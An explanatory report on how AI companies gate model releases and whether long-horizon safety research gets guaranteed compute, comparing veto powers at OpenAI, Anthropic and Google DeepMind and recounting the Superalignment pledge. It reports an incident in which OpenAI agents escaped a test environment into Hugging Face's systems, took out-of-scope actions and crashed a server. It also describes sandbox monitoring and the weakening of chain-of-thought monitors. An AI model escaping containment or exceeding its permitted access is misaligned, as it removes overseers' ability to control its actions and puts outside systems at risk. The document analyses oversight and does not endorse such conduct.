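# Power to block AI releases and protection for long-term safety research

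## How AI companies release models and fund safety research

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. Some have internal checks on releases. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with its safety rules. The same companies employ researchers who study safety problems that may become serious only with much more capable models than today's. Whether the checks mean this research is secure, as people often assume, depends on how a model gets from training to the public and how a company divides staff and computing power among its projects.

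### From training to release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer gradually adjusts until the model predicts text or other data well. In a further phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Nobody writes down in advance what the finished model will do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and treats the largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Much safety testing therefore can't start until there is a model to test.

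OpenAI's 2026 model Astra went through the usual stages of training, internal use, and release to customers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described the training as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Before the release, staff used Astra to look for security holes in OpenAI's own systems and help fix them.

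In November 2026, OpenAI set out its rules for research, internal deployment (use of a model by the company's own staff and systems) and release to outside users in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the live internet and inside an isolated computing environment. If the model gets online anyway, monitoring software alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can also order a halt, and a system called Control Room can then cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning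 run on a frontier model. The company admitted that it was still some way from the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can catch it when it does not. These tests matter because the model can reach the internet and company systems once employees have it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, notes that companies use unreleased models for privileged work, such as automating AI research. A model with hidden aims could do harm through that work before any customer used it. OpenAI can also pause access after employees have the model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote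 new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

Models go through more tests before public release. OpenAI reviews alerts from internal use, and outside parties test its most capable models. A finished model can stay at this stage for months. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. It finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

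Each of these checkpoints is a release gate, which a model must pass before wider use, regardless of who decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's committee oversees the result. OpenAI explained at the time that the panel works from two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards hold.

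### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a company's published rules linking a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) and has revised it many times. These rules depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework requires action. The company picks a kind of harm, such as help with making biological weapons, and describes the ability that would make the harm realistic. It tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add the safeguards the framework lists.

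OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. The company may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical. The company had preliminary evidence of this by August 18, 2026, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

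Thresholds are less clear in practice than on paper. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked, so it also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. In April it reworded the newer version of the threshold to clarify that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI abilities rather than the productivity of researchers. The same update made clear that the company can pause development even when the policy does not require it.

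Governments have started asking for documents like these. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Compute and who divides it

AI research needs people, time and compute, which is processing capacity. Training a new model, answering a customer's question and running almost any experiment all take compute. More compute also tends to produce better models. Pachocki attributes progress in AI mainly to growing computational power, and says that even advances in algorithms tend to go with access to it.

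Compute is scarce, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman expects it to stay that way. At an event covered in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, he said that the world would not have enough compute to meet all the demand. In a video mocked in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, he explained that the popularity of products such as image generation was making it hard for the company to invest in research. Researchers' demand for compute is growing as well. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level in mid-August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025, and AI agents now do much of the troubleshooting. If each researcher can launch more experiments, the queue for chips presumably gets longer.

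Safety work competes for the same compute. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026). Brockman told Stratechery that a lot of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, but he gave no figure.

A company's senior managers normally decide how to divide its compute and staff. Brockman admired the technology behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to cut projects, and it cancelled Sora in favour of work closer to its main aims. Managers can move staff just as quickly. When security became urgent in 2026, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing the company itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people, not AI agents, still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Managers can take back compute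 or staff they assigned in one quarter during the next, unless they have made a binding commitment not to.

### Safety work for the next model and for later ones

Short-horizon safety work consists of the testing, safeguards and fixes for a model that a company is about to use or release, such as pre-release tests and misuse filters. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of test questions and tasks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. (Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.) In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for a misuse filter in which separate models read a user's request and score the reply for danger while the main model is still producing it. A slower check would follow, in which a cheap model skims the exchange and passes anything suspicious to a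 stronger one.

Long-horizon safety research is research that nobody expects to help with the current model or the next one. (OpenAI also uses "long-horizon" to describe models that work on long tasks.) Some of it aims to understand a model's internals. Pachocki compares this to neuroscience because researchers can identify small mechanisms in the network but can't describe its overall workings in a way they fully understand. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model gives a false answer, suppress the pattern, and check whether the answer changes. Finding one such pattern would be far from enough to certify the whole model as honest.

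Another difficulty is supervising AI systems whose work no person fully understands. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI proposed training AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, for instance by pointing out errors that a human grader would have missed. The company's Superalignment team, announced in 2023, had a more ambitious version of this idea. Its leader, Jan Leike, explained on the podcast AXRP, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team aimed to build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI promised the team 20% of its compute but did not deliver it.

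Pachocki regards generalization, or how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, as the fundamental challenge of alignment. His example is an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a boundary against tricking people into helping them throughout, but they took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what training had taught them in other settings. The field has no satisfactory theory of why one lesson carried over and the others did not, and Pachocki doubts that it will get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

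Some projects serve both purposes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a monitor can read those steps for signs of trouble. OpenAI uses this method both to safeguard its present models and to study how they generalize. It also designed an early reasoning model, o1-preview, around the method, hiding the chain of thought mainly so that no one would be under pressure to train it to look good. Pachocki now reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. One possible remedy is a monitor with direct access to the network's internals, so research on internals may matter sooner than the label "long-term" suggests. He adds that most concrete progress on alignment so far has been closely tied to general progress in AI. That makes it hard to say how much any company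 spends on distant problems, since the same experiment can count as safety research, product work or both.

### Why distant work is the easiest to cut

Suppose a manager has one block of compute to assign (the figures here are invented). A product feature has a 90% chance of earning $5 million in six months, for an expected value of $4.5 million. A long-term safety project has a 10% chance of producing something worth $100 million in five years, for an expected value of $10 million. But a company in a fast-moving market discounts the future steeply. At 30% a year, the research is worth about $2.7 million today (10/1.3⁵) and the feature about $3.9 million (4.5/1.3^0.5), so the company would favor the feature. Publishing the research would also pass much of its benefit to rivals and the public. If they received half, the company's own share would fall to about $1.3 million.

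Short-term safety work is much easier to justify in this kind of calculation, because the product cannot launch without its tests and filters. No launch depends on long-term research, so delaying it for a month does no visible harm. After two years without results, a manager cannot easily tell a hard problem from a dead end, and the researchers may not be able to either.

Companies sometimes resist this pull. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but says it has chosen not to prioritize this because it considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent. But the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would speed up the development of everything else the company makes, as well as work on alignment.

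Whoever has authority over releases can influence decisions about one model at a time, and the people who want to ship it. It is unclear whether that authority helps researchers whose results aren't needed for any launch.

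## What a launch veto is

A launch veto is the authority of a named person or body to delay or block a model's release. A release gate is only a checkpoint, and when a model fails a test there, the executive who wants to ship it may be the one who decides whether the failure matters. A launch veto assigns that decision to a specific person or body. Companies' announcements tend to leave out the details that determine how much the veto holder can stop.

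### Seven questions to ask about a veto

1. Who holds it? Outsiders can blame a named officer or committee for a bad decision, which is much harder to do with "the company". It also matters whether the holder gains money or standing when a model ships.
2. Which acts does it cover? The holder may have a say over training, internal deployment, public release or some combination. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so a veto over public releases alone would not have stopped them.
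3. What triggers it? Some holders can act whenever they are worried. Others can act only after a model crosses a capability threshold, so they depend on whoever writes the threshold and runs the tests.
4. Does silence mean yes or no? If a launch needs the holder's approval, it waits for an answer. If the holder only has a right to object, the launch goes ahead unless the holder acts in time.
5. How long does the block last? It might lapse after a fixed period, last until the company makes certain fixes, or have no limit.
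6. Who can override or dismiss the holder? A chief executive who cannot overrule a safety officer may still be able to replace the officer. Whoever can rewrite the policy can also remove the veto.
7. What does the holder get to see? A committee that sees only the launch team's summary will have trouble finding a problem that the launch team missed.

A safety committee has the power to stop a launch whether the release needs its approval or goes ahead unless it objects, but the two rules can give it very different amounts of time. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday and sends the committee the test results on Friday afternoon. If the release needs the committee's approval, the members can take two weeks over the results while the launch waits. If the release goes ahead unless they object, they have a weekend to understand the results, find a problem and agree on what to do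 about it.

### Advice, reports and executive sign-off

An adviser can recommend delaying a launch, but someone else decides and can go ahead without the adviser's agreement. Good advice can still be hard to ignore, particularly when it is in writing, because an executive who overrode it would look reckless after an accident.

A duty to report is weaker still. It obliges someone to tell a board, a regulator or the public about a problem, possibly after the release, and the recipient may have no power to act. Staff reporting channels have the same limit. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An employee can use it to draw attention to a problem, but stopping the launch is up to whoever receives the report.

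Requiring the chief executive to sign off on a launch gives them no new power, since they could already stop it. The signature creates a useful record of who decided, but it adds no independent check, because the chief executive also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. If the launch also needs a safety officer's signature, the officer has a veto for as long as they keep the job.

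### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee began as an advisory body. When the board formed it in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, and the other five members were senior employees, including Pachocki and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose projects they were reviewing.

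In *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024), OpenAI announced an independent oversight committee of four directors, not including Altman. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee could delay a release until the company addressed its concerns. But OpenAI said the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the four directors could stop a launch that the rest of the board, including Altman, wanted.

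A year later the committee's powers became part of a legal settlement. OpenAI wanted to reorganize its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to balance profit with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware must protect the public's interest in it. Both agreed not to object to the plan after OpenAI made certain commitments.

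The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the corporation's board. When committee members or the corporation's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical terms.

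These commitments are harder to undo than a policy on a company website. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

Some of the seven questions are still hard to answer from the text. The committee oversees safety practices in both developing and deploying models, but the only stop the memorandum mentions is halting a release. OpenAI also promised a separate contract that would give the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. If those actions include training runs, the committee may be able to stop one. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

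It is also unclear whether a release can go ahead if the committee says nothing. The memorandum includes both an approval right, which implies that the company has to wait for a yes, and an authority to halt a release, which implies that the release goes ahead unless the committee acts. It describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice, which suggests that major launches were already waiting for the committee's review in 2025.

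No executive has an express right to overrule the committee. But the nonprofit's board granted the committee its powers in a written resolution in September 2024, and it could presumably amend that resolution. OpenAI would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. In September 2026 everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint at least one more director who would serve only the nonprofit.

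Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive, including additional material on safety and security. That is generous access for one part-time director, but much of what he sees will come from the executives whose launches he is reviewing. The committee could question them more effectively if it had its own staff. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire people. Ten months later, he signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation.

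### How the committee has used its authority

For a long time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever delayed a model. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reported that Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Kolter did say the committee could "request delays" until the company put certain protections in place.

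On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more information before its final review had also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

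This is good evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a serious disagreement, such as one over a hold of several months while a competitor was launching. Kolter did not identify the models or explain the reasons, and a company will readily accept a short delay to finish a test. A late release does not by itself show that anyone used a veto, because executives can also hold a model back. OpenAI has not said whether the committee had any part in withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

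The Hugging Face break-in better shows the limits of the committee's role. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27, 2026, and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. These were decisions about whether to continue an experiment, and staff made them within days. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

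It is also unclear whether the committee's authority covers personnel decisions. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, appealed to the committee after OpenAI fired all three from its safety and alignment staff in 2026. They argued that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, and that this fell within the committee's responsibility for safety. That may be so, but neither attorney general's agreement mentions the hiring or firing of researchers, and whether a dismissal counts as an action "relating to safety and security" would depend on the unpublished contract.

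### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is an internal panel separate from the board's committee. OpenAI created the group in December 2023 with the first version of the framework, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company. The "leadership" that can reject their recommendations is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, so executives ordinarily decide whether to launch.

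The group does decide some things itself. Well before any launch, it approves the threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on these models, so if the group overlooks a route to severe harm, there may be no threshold to trigger a review.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group, which would turn the group's advice into a veto. The group's members would still be company leaders whose careers depend on the executives they were blocking, so it would matter much more who could dismiss them.

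The group has a smaller role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the rules written for regulators. Under those rules, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it records why it considers a deployed model's risk acceptable. Recommendations from the group and outside experts inform that record "as available and appropriate". The rules apply mainly to models that outside customers can use.

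The Preparedness Framework also has a rule that could stop a model much earlier. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The rule applies whether or not anyone is worried, but people still have to decide whether the model is at Critical and, later, whether the new safeguards are adequate.

Astra was OpenAI's first chance to apply the rule. Constantin reported that on August 18, 2026, the company announced it was rewriting the framework and had put its largest training run on hold. Ten days later it restarted the run. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had adopted additional protections but had not yet published the updated framework that was supposed to define them, so it was judging its own compliance with a standard it was still writing. The coalition also noticed that the existing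 framework, OpenAI's main set of safety rules, did not mention the committee's power to halt a release against the thresholds. That framework was last revised in April 2025.

### Anthropic's officer, chief executive and trust

At Anthropic, executives decide whether to release a model. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, the officer could act alone to interpret the policy, review major contracts for consistency with it and handle reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying a model.

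The officer could block a launch by refusing to agree to it. But nobody outside management had to agree, and the officer was a co-founder with a large stake in the company, so he was hardly a disinterested judge. One advantage of the arrangement is that a co-founder may be harder to push out than an ordinary employee.

Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. When it introduced the policy in 2023, it said the rules implied a temporary pause in training more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. Version 2.2 still included a pause in training if a model's abilities got ahead of the security it required. Version 3.0 dropped the implied commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading in AI development and that the risk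 of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned partly that a company that paused alone would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In place of the old rule, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, so an executive who wanted to continue would have had to break or change the rule. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but an executive who wants to stop now has to persuade the others.

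As of July 2026, the latest published version of Anthropic's policy was 3.3, in force since May 26. Anthropic's public summaries of version 3.0 and later versions list no change to the officer's authority, though 3.0 rewrote the whole policy. They do list new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic (2026) calls a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Since April, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief them regularly. The trustees own no shares in the company, and in July they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, as a trustee.

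These powers help the trustees find out more, but none of them lets the trustees hold back a model. Their stronger power is the right to choose members of Anthropic's board, which can replace the chief executive. That matters over several years but is of little use a week before a launch. A Risk Report also covers many models at once, some of which customers are already using. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on an earlier checkpoint, the company's review of models before internal deployment.

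Anthropic can also change the rules fairly easily. It issued eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last four months of that period. Many of the changes were sensible. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the work. But when a veto depends on thresholds and test schedules, amending them can weaken it. Under version 2.2, amendments needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust, and no outside party had to agree.

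### Google DeepMind's councils

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached one of the company's "critical capability levels" could become generally available only after a corporate governance body judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company gave its AGI Safety Council as an example of a body that might approve its response to a dangerous ability.

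On paper, this is clearer than OpenAI's policy about what happens when no decision has been made, because the model cannot be released until it is approved. The trigger is narrower, since the requirement applies only to models that have reached a listed level. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation and misalignment to the list, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. The framework does not specify who sits on the councils or whether a senior Google executive could overrule them, so outsiders cannot easily judge the councils' independence.

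### The vetoes compared

The Anthropic column gives the joint decision under version 2.2, with the 2026 change to the trigger.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's officer and chief executive | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | Four directors in 2025, chaired by Kolter | Nobody; the group only advises | Two executives jointly | Internal councils, members not named |
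| Which acts? | Release; possibly development | Advice on development and release | Training and release | General release |
| What triggers it? | The committee's own judgement | Capability thresholds | Thresholds until February 2026; now mostly executives' judgement | Critical capability levels |
| What does silence mean? | Probably no, under the approval right | Leadership can decide regardless | No | No |
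| How long does it last? | Until the company meets the committee's concerns | Not applicable | Until both executives are satisfied | Until a council accepts the safety case |
| Who can override or dismiss? | The nonprofit's board, presumably | OpenAI's leadership | The board | Not stated |
| What does the holder see? | Leadership briefings; the chair also gets board papers | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Internal test and safeguard reports | The safety case |
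| Is there a research budget? | No | No | No amount | No |

The last row bears most directly on long-horizon safety research, though it is not one of the seven questions. None of these documents gives a veto holder a fixed amount or share of money, researchers or compute for research. Anthropic came closest in version 2.2, which made the officer responsible for ensuring the policy had sufficient resources. But the policy set no amount, and the resources were for carrying it out, which mostly means testing models and building safeguards.

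OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists abilities that need more study before the company can set thresholds for them, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test. OpenAI says it is investing in better ways to measure these abilities. In the section on AI that improves itself, the company also says it will need large-scale investment in safety research before models reach the Critical level. The framework sets no amount for either investment, and the advisory group has no authority to demand one.

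The California agreement has a clause that could, in principle, support research. The corporation must give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles disputes about what is reasonable. That right belongs to the whole board, so the committee cannot exercise it alone. The board does not appear to want to use it for research. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research and indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization and said that AI research and safety were the corporation's job.

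## What a guarantee of research capacity is

A research guarantee is a commitment to give safety research a stated amount of staff, compute, money or time for a stated period. A company that says it values safety research, or plans to invest heavily in it, has not given a guarantee, because nobody could later check whether it had kept its word. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment pledge went much further, but the company closed the team within a year. The pledge failed partly because of its wording. A promise about compute also leaves out several things that long-horizon research needs.

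### What long-horizon research needs

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If safety research behaves like AI software research in general, a team that doubles its staff without getting any more compute makes about 46% more progress (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). A team that keeps all its staff but loses 90% of its compute makes about 35% as much progress as before (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35).

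The research also needs people who stay with a problem for years, and a promise to keep a certain headcount protects this only weakly. If a company moves five experienced alignment researchers to a product team and replaces them with five recent graduates, the headcount is the same, but the new people may need a year or two to catch up.

Those people need time away from launches. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model. In such a rush, managers will want to borrow the people who know most about how models go wrong, and long-horizon researchers are obvious candidates. A researcher who helps for two weeks with each of six launches loses nearly a quarter of the year, and probably more, since it takes a while to get back into a hard problem.

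Access to the strongest models is a separate need. Anthropic has long argued that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. A method for detecting deception might work on a small model but fail on a larger one that is better at deceiving, and a team with plenty of chips but only last year's models would not discover the failure. The kind of access needed also depends on the experiment. Some experiments only require sending questions to a model, while others require reading its internal activity or retraining it.

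Finally, researchers need some freedom to choose their questions. Otherwise, a manager could give a team everything else on this list and then ask it to spend the year reducing false alarms in a misuse filter. That may be well worth doing, but it is short-horizon work. Complete freedom also has problems. Pachocki has observed that most concrete progress on alignment has gone along with general progress in AI, which is a reason to keep such a team close to the people building models. A sensible arrangement might let the researchers set their own agenda and have other scientists review it once or twice a year.

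### The terms of a guarantee

Suppose a company promises its long-horizon safety team 10% of the compute it uses for research in every quarter until the end of 2030, and the team gets its share before any product does. Only the board can reduce the share, and an outside auditor publishes the figure each year. This guarantee is complete because it has an amount (10%), a base (the research compute used that quarter), a period, a rule for shortages, a limit on who may cut it and a way to check it. If any one of these were missing, the company could keep its promise and still leave the researchers short of compute.

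The size of a percentage guarantee also depends on its base, which is easy to overlook. Ten percent of all compute is more than 10% of research compute, and both usually grow with the company, while 10% of the compute the company owned when it announced the guarantee stays the same size. A company could also tie the amount to the abilities of its models. The pseudonymous ptd (2026) proposes this in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, using an index of model capability from the research group Epoch AI.

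How the company spreads the resources over the guarantee period matters, as does the period's length. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. In the main version of the model, the lab does better by devoting a lot of compute to safety early, even though this leaves less for customers. This reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when Gan assumed a lower starting risk. Nobody can check those starting risks, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the case for spending early doesn't depend on them, since researchers can apply what they learn in the first year to every later model. A guarantee that delivers most of its compute in the final year is therefore worth less than one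 that delivers the same total evenly.

The rule for dividing compute in a shortage can matter more than the amount promised. For example, a company with 100 units of compute might plan to give 60 to customers, 30 to capability research and 10 to safety research. If a new product becomes popular and customers need 75, the three uses together need 115. If safety research comes first, it still gets 10. If every use takes an equal percentage cut, it gets 8.7. If it comes last, it gets nothing, because customers take 75 and capability research takes the remaining 25. The company could describe its policy as "10% for safety" in all three cases. Brockman expects compute to stay scarce, so a company would have to apply its rule often.

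The compute that a guarantee protects has to be taken from another use. Gan found that if it comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as they would without the guarantee, but if it comes from capability research, they arrive later. The delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models, and society spends longer exposed to the risks of each level of capability along the way. Gan concluded that the better choice depends on how much customers stand to gain once the lab finishes its period of rapid progress. If they stand to gain a lot, it is better to take the compute from them than to delay the finish. If they stand to gain less, the lab should take some from capability research too.

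A guarantee of research capacity is only a plan if the person who made it can cancel it without anyone else's permission. A chief executive who needs the board's agreement to cut safety research at least has to explain the decision to people who aren't running the launch. Agreement from an outside party, such as a regulator, would be even harder to get.

A reasonable objection to restricting managers like this is that nobody knows in advance how much compute safety research can use well, and a protected budget can keep a failed project going for years. One answer is to protect the total and let researchers move it freely among projects. Another is that in Gan's model, among rules that held safety's share constant, committing to a share before anyone knew how well safety research would work did little harm. The exception was safety work that also made models more capable, which could be a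 large exception because the same experiment can serve both purposes.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), worded the company's promise in two slightly different ways. Near the top, it said OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Further down, it said OpenAI would dedicate this compute over the next four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." OpenAI said the new team would be its main bet on basic research and that it expected many other teams to contribute.

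This was specific for a corporate promise. It stated an amount, the base it was measured against, a period and a purpose. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quoted Leike's comment that "20% of compute is not a small amount" and reported that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the new one.

But OpenAI did not define "secured", which might mean chips it was already running or everything it had contracted for. It also did not say what would happen in a shortage, who could reduce the amount or how anyone would check. Many readers missed the words "to date". A South China Morning Post headline described the project as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a far bigger commitment.

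The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them. The following week, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) described what had happened to the compute, based on interviews with half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

OpenAI had given the team compute from its ordinary budget, which it reassessed every quarter, and the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute inside the company, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

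One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But the source said that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

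All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But Leike gave a similar account publicly after resigning, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The first account implies that the pledge depended on one executive's standing in the company, while the second implies that it never had much effect on the budget. A rule about priority in shortages would have helped in either case, because the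 team would not have needed an influential executive to argue for it.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike with a joint post that thanked him and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. As Kahn understood it, they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. That view is defensible, since an idea that nobody can try on a real model may turn out to be useless. Acting on it also moves resources away from the long-term research that OpenAI had promised the 20% to, and into short-term work.

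### OpenAI's reading of the pledge

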